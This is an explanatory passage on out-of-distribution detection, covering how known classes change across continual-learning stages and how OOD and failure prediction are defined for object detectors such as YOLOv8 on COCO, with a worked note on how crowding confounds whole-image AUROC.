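In continual learning, a model learns new classes in stages without starting again from the beginning. A raccoon is OOD while the model knows only dogs, cats and cars, but becomes ID once someone teaches it raccoons. Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, therefore define the known classes at each stage as all the classes taught so far:

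known classes after stage b = Y_1 ∪ Y_2 ∪ … ∪ Y_b

Every OpenOOD benchmark depends on a fixed division into ID and OOD datasets, but in continual learning this division has to change with each training stage. The detector may also need updating, because further training changes the features and the class averages stored for the Mahalanobis score no longer match them. Continual-learning methods that store class averages often recalculate them from a few saved images after each stage.

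Networks trained in stages tend to favor the classes they learned most recently, which is a problem for logit-based scores because an image of an older class may get low logits and look unfamiliar. Outlier exposure is awkward too, because the outliers used in training may include classes that the network has to learn later. If a network has been trained to give uniform probabilities for raccoons, for example, that training would have to be reversed when raccoons become a known class.

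Gupta and colleagues organized 15 continual-learning methods and 17 detection methods and tested more than 450 combinations in several settings. They cite a smaller benchmark in which detection got worse as the classifier forgot older classes, but they criticize its equal numbers of ID and OOD images as unrealistic. A detector's results on a fixed classifier may not hold in continual learning, because the method that protects older classes from being forgotten also changes the features and logits the detector uses.

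### Objects within an image

An object detector draws a box around each object it recognizes and ignores the rest of the picture, which makes it unclear what counts as an OOD image. For example, a photograph of a dog next to a raccoon contains both a known and an unknown object. A detector trained to find dogs can correctly ignore the raccoon, and it makes an error only if it labels the raccoon a dog or misses the dog.

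*FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) keeps the approach of the image benchmarks, with near, far and "farther" OOD groups, and adds measures from open-set recognition. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) evaluates whether the object detector has missed a person, rather than whether the input is novel. It runs the widely used detector YOLOv8 on photographs from the COCO dataset. An image counts as unsafe if YOLOv8 misses at least one person in it at a confidence threshold of 0.5.

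A predicted box counts as correct if the area it shares with the labelled box is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover. A box of the same size as the labelled one fails if it is shifted sideways by a third of its width, because the two then share exactly half of the total area.

The study also uses six sets of images with a changed appearance, including sketches, tattoos and bad weather. Full-spectrum detection would always accept a sketch of a person, but this study counts the sketch as unsafe only if YOLOv8 misses the person.

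Labelling whole images makes the results harder to interpret. The 2,693 validation images contain 10,777 people, an average of four per image. If an object detector had an independent 10% chance of missing each person, it would miss at least one in 10% of the images with one person, 34% of those with four and 65% of those with ten. A failure predictor could therefore get a fairly good AUROC just by estimating the number of people in each image. Comparing only images with the same number of people would show whether it can predict failures beyond the effect of crowding.
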